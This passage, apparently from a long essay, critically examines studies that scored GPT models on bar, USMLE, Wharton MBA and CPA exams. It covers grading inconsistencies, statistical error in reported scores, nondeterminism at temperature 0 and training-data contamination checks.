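In defence of Katz and colleagues, their preprint gave the percentile in a footnote, and Martínez praises the paper for documenting its scores well. But Katz's university also used the figure when it announced the study, saying that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, good enough for the 90th percentile. That statement pairs a percentile for the whole exam with the share of correct answers on its multiple-choice half. At the launch, ABA Journal attributed the near-90th percentile to Katz and Bommarito.

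The two had promised Reuters that the final version of their paper would correct "points of confusion". The main text of that version, published in April 2024, gives no percentile for the total score. On the essays, Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce NCBE's grading process. They argue that an error large enough to change their conclusions is unlikely, given the "good" answers, their debates over each mark and the outside readers. They add that GPT-4 would probably pass even with much lower written marks. This is a sound defence of the pass, but Martínez never disputed that GPT-4 passed. He wrote that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn that result.

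OpenAI's launch made the percentile famous, but as far as the press coverage shows, the company never publicly defended it against these objections. It did not respond to Reuters in time for the 2023 article and declined to comment to Tech Brew in 2024. When Live Science asked about the study, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where the only relevant information is that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX ran the exam.

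## Medical, business and accounting exams

While law professors were testing ChatGPT, other researchers tested OpenAI's models on exams for doctors, managers and accountants. Two teams used the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and published their papers a day apart in February 2023. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, reported scores between 42% and 64%. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, concluded that ChatGPT was at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the exam.

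The other two studies date from January. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT a B to B− on questions from his business-school final. *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003 on accounting questions. Its team included both researchers from the first bar-exam study.

| Study | Questions | Model | Prompt | Runs | Grading | Result |
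|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues | 350 official USMLE samples | ChatGPT, version not given | As printed, without options, or with a request for reasons | One reported per format | Two physicians, and a third for disagreements | As printed: 36%, 57% and 56% on Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| Gilson and colleagues | 189 official USMLE samples, 200 from a commercial question bank | ChatGPT, 15 December 2022 | Question and options | One reported | By hand, against the answer key | Steps 1 and 2: 64% and 58% on the samples, 44% and 42% on the question bank |
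| Terwiesch | 5 from his own final | ChatGPT, version not given | As printed, then hints on two | One, with a retry on one question | The professor, who knew it was ChatGPT | B to B− |
| Bommarito and colleagues | 40 official accounting samples, 208 of their own | text-davinci-003 | Many, including 10 on their own questions | Over 700, of which 180 on their own questions | A program | 14% on the samples, 55% on their own |

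### Two sets of medical scores

Future doctors take the USMLE in three Steps. Step 1 covers basic science and usually comes after two years of medical school. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge covers diagnosis and treatment. Candidates for Step 3 have generally worked as doctors for at least six months. Both teams used the sample questions from past exams that the USMLE website offers.

Eight people typed in the questions for Kung's team, starting a new chat each time. They asked every question without its answer options, then exactly as printed, and then with a request to justify the choice. Gilson and colleagues tested only Steps 1 and 2, and entered only the question and its options. They used the same version of ChatGPT that Choi had used for the Minnesota law exams.

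Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, compared the two papers and repeated the test. They work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the exam, and they put every sample question to ChatGPT three times in February and March 2023. These are the scores for multiple-choice questions without a request for reasons:

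| Exam | Kung and colleagues, evasive answers wrong | Kung and colleagues, evasive answers removed | Gilson and colleagues | Yaneva and colleagues, text-only questions, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 36.1% | 55.8% | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Step 2 | 56.9% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 70.1% |
| Step 3 | 55.7% | 61.3% | Not tested | 61.8% |

The two early papers report similar scores on Step 2 but very different ones on Step 1, partly because ChatGPT sometimes avoided choosing an option. Kung's team called such answers indeterminate. On Step 1, the percentages imply that ChatGPT got 43 of 119 questions right and gave indeterminate answers to 42. Excluding those 42, it got 43 of 77 right, or 55.8%.

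Kung and colleagues published scores that count evasive answers as wrong and higher scores that leave them out. Only the lower scores follow the rules of the exam, because, as Yaneva and colleagues point out, a candidate who does not answer a question gets it wrong. The Jerusalem Post reported the higher scores, which ranged from 52% to 75%. The 75% was for Step 1 without answer options, and it falls to 45% if evasive answers count as wrong. Gilson and colleagues marked every answer as either correct or incorrect, so evasive answers cannot have inflated their 64%.

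Marking open-ended answers also took more judgement. ChatGPT's score on the open-ended Step 3 questions rose from 55.7% to 61.5% between the December 2022 preprint and the journal version, while its score on the printed multiple-choice versions rose by less than a point. The physicians probably re-marked the same answers, since the number of questions sent to the third physician also rose, from 11 to 21.

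### Missing pictures

ChatGPT could only read text at the time, so both teams set out to remove questions with pictures. Gilson and colleagues also removed those with tables of answers, which left 87 questions for Step 1 and 102 for Step 2.

The question counts in the other study are inconsistent. Kung and colleagues had 305 questions left in the preprint, 93 of them from Step 1, and 350 in the journal version, where the counts for the three Steps add up to only 343. Both versions give a Step 1 score of 36.1%, which is possible with 119 questions (43 right) but not with 93. The other scores that include evasive answers also fit 119, 109 and 122 questions in both versions, and these add up to 350. The journal's count of 102 for Step 2 is therefore probably a misprint for 109.

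Yaneva and colleagues found only 93 text-only questions in the whole Step 1 sample. If Kung's team scored 119 questions, about 26 with missing pictures must have stayed in, and ChatGPT may well have given evasive answers to those. Kung and colleagues suggest instead that ChatGPT scored low on Step 1 because people find basic science difficult and it inherited this weakness from them.

Missing pictures cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies. Even if ChatGPT got all 26 questions with missing pictures wrong, its score on the rest would be 43 out of 93, or 46%, far below the 64% that Gilson's team found. Kung and colleagues wrote their preprint about three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so they may have used an earlier version. Their physicians may also have been more willing to classify an answer as evasive.

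Even when researchers remove picture questions correctly, the score can change. In Yaneva's three runs, ChatGPT averaged 63% on the full Step 1 sample and 68% on the text-only questions. Removing the picture questions made no difference on Step 2. ChatGPT still got 46% of the Step 1 picture questions right, and it sometimes described in detail a graph it had not been shown. Some of these questions may be answerable without the picture, but nobody has tested whether students could also answer them without it.

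### Harder practice questions

Gilson and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 100 questions for each Step from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank that many medical students use. It scored 44% on Step 1 and 42% on Step 2, 20 and 16 points below its scores on the official samples. The same version of ChatGPT thus seemed to pass Step 1 on one set of practice questions and fail it badly on another.

AMBOSS records how its users do, so this part of the study has a human comparison that the official samples lack. ChatGPT's 44% put it at the 30th percentile of users. With the tip that AMBOSS offers for each question, it scored 56%, which put it at the 66th percentile. ChatGPT did much worse on the questions that AMBOSS rates as difficult. Without tips, it got 9 of the 14 easiest Step 1 questions right and none of the 9 hardest.

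Two later studies used nearly all the text-only questions in the same bank, and ChatGPT did much better. It got 55.8% of 2,377 Step 1 questions right in *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT’s performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, and 57.7% of 3,000 Step 2 questions in *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*. Chance can easily move a score on 100 questions by up to ten points, but these scores are 12 and 16 points higher than Gilson's. Gilson's team may have drawn unusually hard questions, or ChatGPT may have improved by the later studies.

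Gilson and colleagues also gave the official questions to text-davinci-003 (which they call InstructGPT), the model from the first bar-exam study. It scored 52% on Step 1 and 53% on Step 2, which was 13 and 5 points below ChatGPT.

### A pass mark of about 60%

No medical study tested ChatGPT on a real USMLE, because the live questions are secret. "Passed" meant that it got about 60% of some practice questions right. The USMLE program says that candidates typically need about that share to pass, but that the exact figure varies by Step and exam version.

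In their preprint, Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range", but none of its scores there reached 60% when evasive answers were counted as wrong, which is the exam's own rule. In the journal version they wrote, more fairly, that it "approaches" the range. Its only score above 60% under that rule was 61.5% on open-ended Step 3 questions, a format that candidates never see.

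Gilson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed at the level expected of a third-year medical student. This conclusion rests on the official Step 1 questions, where ChatGPT got 56 of 87 right and needed 53 to reach 60%. It scored below 60% on Step 2 and on both AMBOSS sets.

Yaneva's team had the strongest case for a pass. In all three runs, ChatGPT scored above 60% on the full samples for Steps 1 and 2, which they call consistent with passing. They are more doubtful about Step 3, because its sample questions are easier than the real ones and the real exam also includes simulated cases. Their abstract mentions one Step 3 run below 60%, but their results show two, at 59.1% and 58.4%.

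The USMLE pass mark is also low compared with medical students' typical scores. According to Yaneva and colleagues, first-time candidates from accredited US and Canadian schools average about two standard deviations above it. If their scores follow a bell curve, a model exactly at the pass mark would beat only about 2% of them. ChatGPT, which came close to passing, would therefore rank near the bottom of this group.

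This is no longer true of newer models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 93.3%, 97.5% and 94.9% of official practice questions for Steps 1, 2 and 3.

### Five questions from a Wharton final

Christian Terwiesch teaches operations management, the study of how businesses organise production and services, and wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on it. He pasted five of his exam questions into ChatGPT without changing them and graded the answers himself:

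| Question | First answer | After help |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bottleneck in an iron-ore plant | A+ | None given |
| Work out how much stock an art dealer needs | A+ | None given |
| Find the bottleneck in a cranberry plant | C at best | B− at best |
| Work out the average wait at a voting machine | About a C | B |
| Choose the correct statements about Kanban cards, which control the flow of work in a factory | A+ | None given |

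ChatGPT correctly identified the dryer as the bottleneck in the cranberry question, but only by luck. To get the receiving station's capacity, it multiplied five unloading docks by eight minutes and 75 barrels, when it should have divided by the eight minutes. It also got the multiplication wrong, writing 300 barrels an hour instead of 3,000. The correct capacity is about 2,800 barrels an hour. At 300, the receiving station would have been the bottleneck, so ChatGPT's conclusion contradicted its own calculation.

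On the voting machine question, ChatGPT answered 50 minutes instead of 25. Terwiesch told it to use queueing theory, and it found a suitable formula but did not produce an answer. When he asked it to try again, it answered 30 minutes, which wrongly includes the five minutes spent voting. The next day, it answered the original question correctly without a hint. Terwiesch wondered whether it had learned from his feedback or he had been lucky. Luck seems more likely, unless he was continuing the same chat, in which case the hint was still part of ChatGPT's input.

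He set the overall grade by judgement rather than by averaging. If an A+ counts as 4.33 and a C as 2, the five first answers average 3.4, or about a B+. He may have given the harder questions more weight, but he does not explain how he combined the grades.

Knowing who wrote an answer can affect how a grader marks it, as the Kanban question shows. Terwiesch had included the statement that Kanban always reduces inventory as a trick, intending it to be false. ChatGPT called it correct and added "if implemented correctly". He decided that ChatGPT had seen through the trick and gave it an A+. A program with an answer key would have marked the answer wrong. With a zero for that question, the average drops from 3.4 to about 2.5, between a C+ and a B−.

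A student who added the same words might have received the same generous reading. But Terwiesch was grading only ChatGPT's answers, and he jokes that by the fourth question he had developed "quite an emotional attachment" to it. Grading the answers blind among student papers, as at Minnesota, would have made it easier to hold ChatGPT and the class to the same standard. Terwiesch gives no student marks for his five questions, so readers can't compare ChatGPT's B with his class's results.

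Students could once skip Terwiesch's course by passing a waiver exam. He thinks ChatGPT would have passed it "by a very small margin". Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own magazine, nevertheless answered the question in his title with "a solid 'yes'", although an MBA requires many courses and ChatGPT had answered five questions from one. The Poets&Quants headline *ChatGPT Just Passed This Wharton Professor’s Final Exam* also went further than the study, which used only some of his exam questions. Current models are unlikely to repeat ChatGPT's arithmetic mistakes.

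### Accounting with and without sums

Accountants in the United States qualify by passing the Uniform CPA Examination, which has four sections. In 2022, between 45% and 61% of candidates passed each section. Bommarito and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-003 would struggle with calculations, so they prepared one test with calculations and one without.

The test with calculations was the official online sample of the section on tax and business law. Of its 40 questions, 24 ask for an amount of money, often worked out from tables and documents. The model usually got one to three of those 24 right. On the 15 multiple-choice questions, it averaged between 22% and 28%, depending on the prompt, while guessing would give about 23%. It scored 14.4% overall, which the researchers did not suggest was close to passing.

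For the other test, they wrote 208 multiple-choice questions. These covered all four sections of the exam but only the lower two of its four skill levels. The lead author, Jillian Bommarito, is a certified public accountant. They ran the model on this test 180 times, three times for every combination of ten prompts, three temperatures and two "best of" settings. It averaged 55.1%, and the best combination reached 57.6%, the figure in the abstract.

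Bommarito and colleagues describe this as approaching human performance, but they had no human scores to compare it with, because the exam's publisher does not release the share of questions that candidates get right. They reported the share of candidates who pass each section instead. They rightly warn against comparing pass rates directly with scores, since a 50% pass rate does not mean that the average candidate gets half the questions right. They also judged for themselves that their questions were at least as hard as real ones of the same kind.

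More than half of the model's correct answers came with a correct explanation and reference, but about 37% of all explanations cited at least one source that did not exist. The marking program checked only the answer letter, as in the bar-exam study.

This study is still the easiest of the four to check, because Bommarito and colleagues published their 208 questions, the code and thousands of the model's replies. They could do this because they had written the questions themselves, but that also means nobody knows what score would be a pass. The official sample is closer to the real exam, and anyone can take it for free, but the researchers were not allowed to republish it.

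## Prompts, random variation and different question sets

Text-davinci-003 answered 50.3% of multiple-choice bar questions correctly in December 2022 and 45.1% in March 2023. The same researchers ran both tests on a model of the same name. A score can change this much even if the model doesn't, because it also depends on the prompt, the choice of questions and random variation in the answers.

### Two bar scores for one model

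Katz and colleagues give two reasons for the drop from 50.3% to 45.1%. The first figure was the best prompt's score, while the second is an average over all runs, and the practice exam was new. They tell readers to compare the 45.1% with the 42–46% in the earlier study's tables.

Bommarito and Katz give the 42–46% range in one sentence of the revised version of January 2023, as the average for "most" of their prompts. In the first version, they had written only that results did not vary much between many of the prompts. Nobody outside the team can check the range against published runs, because the tables of repeated runs, both in the preprint and in the files published with the code, cover only the prompt that worked best. No combination of settings in those tables averages below 48.0%.

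It also leaves out the best prompt, so it does not average everything they tried. If the other 66 of the 107 runs averaged between 42% and 46%, all 107 averaged between about 45% and 47.5%. The 2023 score is at the bottom of that range.

In the 2023 study, Katz and colleagues report how often the correct answer was among text-davinci-003's first three choices, alongside the first-choice scores that average 45.1%. The model must therefore have ranked at least three options in those runs. In December, the prompt that asked for exactly three had averaged 50%. If the 2023 runs used that prompt, 45.1% should be compared with 50%, and reporting the best prompt would explain very little of the gap. The change of exam questions would then be the more likely reason.

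### How much luck there is in 200 questions

An exam paper is a sample. NCBE could have picked 200 other questions that were just as suitable, and a model that can answer half of all such questions would get more than 100 right on some papers and fewer on others. The standard error of a score is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For p = 0.5 and n = 200 it is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. On about 95% of papers, the model would score within 7 points of its true rate.

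When a model takes two different papers, both scores contain this error. The standard error of the difference is

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 percentage points.

The drop from 50.3% to 45.1% could easily be due to chance. It is about one standard error, and two equally hard exam papers would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

Scores in single subjects vary far more, because each rests on about 30 questions:

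| Subject | December 2022 | March 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 62.8% | 45.7% | −17.1 |
| Torts | 61.7% | 45.7% | −16.0 |
| Civil procedure | 52.0% | 39.1% | −12.9 |
| Constitutional law | 49.0% | 45.9% | −3.1 |
| Real property | 45.0% | 52.9% | +7.9 |
| Contracts | 44.7% | 37.0% | −7.7 |
| Criminal law and procedure | 35.0% | 49.8% | +14.8 |

With so few questions, the standard error of each change is about 13 points. The root-mean-square change in the table is 12 points, so the subject scores moved about as much as they would from chance in the choice of questions alone.

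### Reruns do not replace new questions

Giving a model the same exam many times does not reduce this error, although published confidence intervals can suggest that it does. Martínez reports that GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over his 50 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.7% to 76.4%, and 75.7% over the 18 original runs, with an interval of 74.2% to 77.1%. The formula above produces these widths if one counts 50 runs of 200 questions as 10,000 separate questions, and 18 runs as 3,600. By the same method, 5,000 runs would shrink the interval to less than a tenth of a point either way, even though GPT-4 would still have answered only 200 different questions.

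His interval is a fair guide to what GPT-4 would average if somebody gave it the same paper again, though it is probably too wide, because a model tends to repeat its answer to the same question. For a new paper, the calculation has to use n = 200, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points and an interval from about 70% to 82%. That is nearly ten points either way on the exam's scale, so GPT-4's total of 298 could be anything from 288 to 308, or from about the 51st to the 72nd percentile of first-time candidates by Martínez's method, even if every essay mark was right.

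The files from the first bar study contain the same miscount. Bommarito and Katz list a standard error of 1.4 points for six runs with the same temperature and "best of" setting, which is correct only if those runs contained 1,254 different questions. Each run used the same 209 questions, so the standard error for a new exam is about 3.5 points, however many times the model takes the old one.

Comparing two prompts or two models is more reliable when both are tested on the same exam, because an unusually hard question then lowers both scores. The scores for Martínez's bare prompt and his prompt with worked examples differed by 8.6 points on the same questions, which is strong evidence that the prompt mattered. If each prompt had been tested on a different exam, the same gap would have been borderline evidence.

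Researchers often take older models' scores from other studies, and so lose the advantage of testing every model on the same questions. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (Shahriar, Lund and colleagues, 2024) compares three OpenAI models on the medical licensing exam. It lists GPT-3.5 at 51.7%, GPT-4 at 90.0% and GPT-4o at 83.1%, and attributes GPT-4o's lower score to a design that favours speed over difficult tasks. But GPT-4o answered 118 official Step 1 sample questions, while GPT-4's score came from 80 different questions in another team's study. Even if the two sets were equally hard, the seven-point gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to need an explanation based on the model's design.

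The figure for GPT-3.5 is even less comparable. Its 201 correct answers out of 389 match the combined total for all four question sets in the study by Gilson and colleagues, which included Step 2 questions and 200 questions from a harder commercial bank. Gilson's team found 64% on the official Step 1 questions alone, so about 13 points of the 31-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o seem to come from the mixture of questions.

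### Reporting the best of several prompts

The best prompt's score is usually too high, because some prompts happen to suit the questions on a particular paper.

A calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that seven prompts are equally good, and that each would average 45% over a very large number of questions. Suppose also that for any two of these prompts, the model is right with one and wrong with the other on a fifth of the questions. On a 200-question paper, the seven scores then spread around their common average with a standard deviation of

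√(0.2 ÷ (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The highest of seven random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the middle, and 1.35 × 2.2 ≈ 3. The researcher would on average publish a score of 48% for a model whose true rate is 45% with every prompt. The bonus grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Prompts tried | Average bonus on 50 questions | Average bonus on 200 questions |
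|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 7 | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 8.3 points | 4.2 points |

In the first bar study, the prompt for ranking three options averaged about six points more than most of the others. By this calculation, luck could account for up to half of that lead. It may well account for less, because the averages for most of the other prompts lay within four points of each other. If those prompts were equally good, that narrow range suggests that luck added closer to two points than three. Ranking therefore probably did help on that question set, though by less than six points. The natural test would be to compare the prompts on the newer question set, but Katz and colleagues do not report text-davinci-003's results there for each prompt.

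The subject scores are a clearer example of random variation. Evidence and torts attracted attention because they were the model's two best subjects out of seven, but their scores fell the most on the next paper. Criminal law, its worst subject, rose the most. When scores are noisy, the highest and lowest can be expected to move back towards the middle.

In the accounting study by Bommarito and colleagues, the average of 55.1% over all 60 combinations of prompt and settings is likewise a safer estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind than the best combination's 57.6%.

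A careless prompt can hide what a model can do, so there is still a good argument for searching for the best one, as long as the researcher then measures the model's score on questions that weren't used in the search.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

In December 2022, the same prompt apparently produced different answers even at temperature 0, where the answer should in principle always be the same. Bommarito and Katz ran their exam questions twice at temperature 0, with all other listed settings also identical. According to their files, the correct answer was among the model's first two choices a total of 299 times across the two runs. Two identical runs would have given an even total, so at least one answer must have changed, unless an API request failed.

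*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, traces such changes to the way servers group users' requests. The explanation starts with rounding, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. If it keeps three digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a language model needs a vast number of such sums for every word.

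The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of a chip can compute a whole sum by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds up the parts, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. The same question to the same model can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at quiet and busy times.

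Most of these differences are too small to affect the answer, but they matter when two words are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. At temperature 0 the program picks the most probable word, however small its lead. Every later word depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can diverge further as they go on.

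Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

Engineers had often blamed the variation instead on the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work. Yuan and colleagues also describe the order of addition as depending on how the chip schedules its tasks. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for the calculations that produce an answer. When it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results matched to the last digit. It then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came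 out the same. This is strong evidence for its own explanation, at least on the model it tested, but outsiders cannot check what happened on OpenAI's servers in 2022.

The remedy makes models slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Less than two weeks after the lab published its work, the developers of SGLang, a free program for running models, announced a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In 50 trials of one prompt, the mode reduced the number of different outputs from up to 18 to one. Researchers can switch on such a mode when they run an open model themselves, but with a company's API they depend on what the company offers.

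Changes in hardware and batch size affect scores more when the test is short and the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual low-precision numbers, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation of about 9 points on a 2024 school mathematics competition with 30 questions, each worth more than 3 points, and about 1 point on a test of 500 mathematics questions. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on either test. Using more digits per number removed nearly all of the variation.

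Text-davinci-003's bar exam answers had few chances to vary between runs because the model returned only a few letters per question. Models that write thousands of words of reasoning before choosing an option have many more points where two words can be almost equally likely and either might be chosen.

### Unstable answers to legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether a model would give different answers when asked repeatedly who should win the same lawsuit. Variation is harmless when either answer is acceptable, as with an arbitrary choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

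Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose 500 US federal appeals court cases on which experts had disagreed, with two judges outvoting a third. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three with the facts and two with the best arguments, one for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. The researchers asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should prevail. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the other settings as far as each company allowed. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

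| Model | Temperature | Questions | Unstable on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 500 | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0 | 500 | 252 | 50.4% |
| o1 | 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% |

OpenAI does not let users change o1's temperature, so some variation in its answers was inevitable. Its rate is based on only 50 questions, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way. All four models are now several generations old, and their rates are weak evidence about current models.

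The rates are also minimums, because an unstable question can count as stable by chance. If a model names the other party once in 20 answers on average, all 20 attempts will still agree 36% of the time. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were nearly stable, though, with only one or a few answers differing from the rest.

The models were mostly unstable on different cases, but all three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In a commercial speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not.

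Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also checked how often the models agreed with the court. GPT-4o did so 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. The researchers report a margin of error of 0.98 points for each figure and conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance and Gemini 1.5 did worse. But they calculated that margin by treating 20 answers to each of 500 questions as answers to 10,000 separate questions, the same mistake as in the bar-exam studies. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 points, and none of the three results is clearly different from chance.

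These cases are a severe test because the researchers chose them for being hard to decide. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that each one requires a model to weigh all the issues in a case, not just decide what a legal term means. Multiple-choice bar questions have one agreed answer, so a model should change its answer on fewer of them. Answers can still vary on professional exams, particularly with small models. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), a study of a patent-attorney exam, the researchers repeatedly asked models to mark the same four statements true or false. At a temperature of 0.5, small models such as Llama 3.1 8B returned five different patterns of answers. At 0.3, the two strongest models repeated their most common answer almost every time.

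Later work has also looked at variation in models that mark answers, as the automatic grader in the LEXam test does. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) deals with verdicts that vary even though the judging model stays fixed. If the grader varies too, the same essay can get different scores.

On a long multiple-choice exam, random changes in individual answers largely cancel out. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 180 of 200 questions and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its total will vary with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. Even if 100 answers varied this way, the standard deviation would be only 2.5 points, less than the 3.5 that comes from the choice of questions. GPT-4's nearly identical averages in Martínez's reruns are therefore compatible with frequent changes in its individual answers.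 A lawyer who asks about one case doesn't benefit from this averaging, nor did the professors who gave ChatGPT each essay question once and graded the answer.

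## Memorised questions and what a human exam measures in a model

If a model learned the exam questions during training, which researchers call contamination, repeating the exam or making it longer cannot correct the model's score. Like a candidate who has seen a leaked exam paper, the model can give right answers without being able to solve new questions of the same kind. This can happen even if the model has not stored a question word for word, because a lightly edited copy or a discussion of the question in the training text can make the right answer more probable.

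Only the company can check directly whether exam questions were in the training data, by searching it. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built its dataset in its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can only probe the model, for example by giving it the start of an exam question and seeing whether it continues word for word. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) argue in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that such probing can miss contamination, because some companies filter out replies that closely copy the training text and because a model can benefit from text it cannot recite.

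Even when anyone can download a model, its maker may keep the training data secret, so checking whether the model has already seen the exam questions may be no easier. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, tested two of Meta's downloadable Llama models on bar questions and could not guarantee that the models had never seen the questions before.

### Precautions in the early studies

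For their 2022 test, Bommarito and Katz chose a practice exam because they thought the model was unlikely to have learned from it. The exam's price and format probably reduced that risk. NCBE sold the practice materials for about $300. The answers were in a table at the back, so even a model trained on the file would have seen each question far from its answer. The exam's date offered no protection, because it was from 2019 and OpenAI had trained its GPT-3.5 models on text from before the last quarter of 2021.

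The questions came from past exams, and past bar questions also appear in online study materials. Fernandes and colleagues collected 1,514 of them from such materials, each with its answer and an explanation. Text-davinci-003 could have learned some of the questions in the 2019 paper from similar materials.

The July 2022 essays and drafting tasks in the GPT-4 study were newer than most of GPT-4's training data. Using recent material is a strong precaution against memorisation when the questions are newly written, but a much weaker one for the multiple-choice half, because NCBE's practice exam reuses older questions.

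*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024), a study of specialist exams for Polish doctors, had a similar problem. The official questions came out in April 2023, after the training data for two of the tested models ended, but candidates could have discussed the questions online before then. The third model's training data ran to December 2023, so for that model the researchers relied on the answer letters being in a separate file from the questions.

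Kung and colleagues used sample medical questions released in June 2022. They searched Google for a random selection of them to check that no answers or explanations had been online before January 2022, a cautious cutoff because it is slightly later than the end of the GPT-3.5 training data. But they checked only some of the questions, and Google does not index some sources, such as question banks behind a paywall.

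The Minnesota professors had the best protection against memorised questions because they used their own unpublished finals. ChatGPT's training data surely included material about similar cases, but the students had read about similar cases too.

### OpenAI's search for copied text

OpenAI could search the training data itself. For its other exams, as for the bar exam, its program looked for three random 50-character strings from each question. It ignored spaces and symbols, and a single match was enough to count the question as contaminated. OpenAI then calculated each exam score with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower one. These are some of the results:

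| Exam | Questions found in the training data | GPT-4's score on those | GPT-4's score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| Law School Admission Test (LSAT) | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| Practice questions for physicians | 19% | 73% | 75% |
| Uniform Bar Examination | 0% | None found | 74.5% |

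GPT-4 did worse on the contaminated questions about as often as it did better, and OpenAI concludes that contamination had little effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the two groups of questions may not be equally hard. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 25 of the 39 contaminated questions right and 51 of the other 61. That gap is about two standard errors, so the contaminated questions were probably harder. Memory could have raised GPT-4's score on them without bringing it up to the score on the rest.

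Any copies the search missed would also make the comparison less reliable, because they would count as clean questions. Without spaces, 50 characters is about ten words, so a copy with one word changed in every eight would never produce a match. The search can also miss partial copies. If a web page quotes only the first half of an 800-character question, each random string has a 47% chance of falling entirely within the quoted half, and all three will fail to match about 15% of the time.

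The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (March 2023). They argue that it would not detect a question with changed names and numbers. That claim is slightly too strong, since one of the three strings could fall between the changes and still match. They would have preferred a method that compares the meaning of two texts, although they admit that there is no objective threshold for when two texts are too similar.

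OpenAI did not search the smaller dataset of human feedback used in the last stage of training, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question. Its table also wrongly lists 400 questions for the bar exam, so it is unclear how many of the real ones the program searched for.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes contamination checks on the professional exams, and two tables in its appendix list the bar exam with 0% contamination. The legal scholar Eliza Mik overlooked this when she wrote in *Caveat Lector* (2024) that OpenAI's documentation is "silent" on whether it checked the bar exam. She cites a passage about checks on traditional AI benchmarks, and points out that the bar exam is not one. She is right, though, that outsiders cannot verify the result without the training data. If one trusts OpenAI, the 0% is good evidence that GPT-4 had not seen exact copies of the questions,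 but much weaker evidence about paraphrases and online discussions.

### Before and after the cutoff

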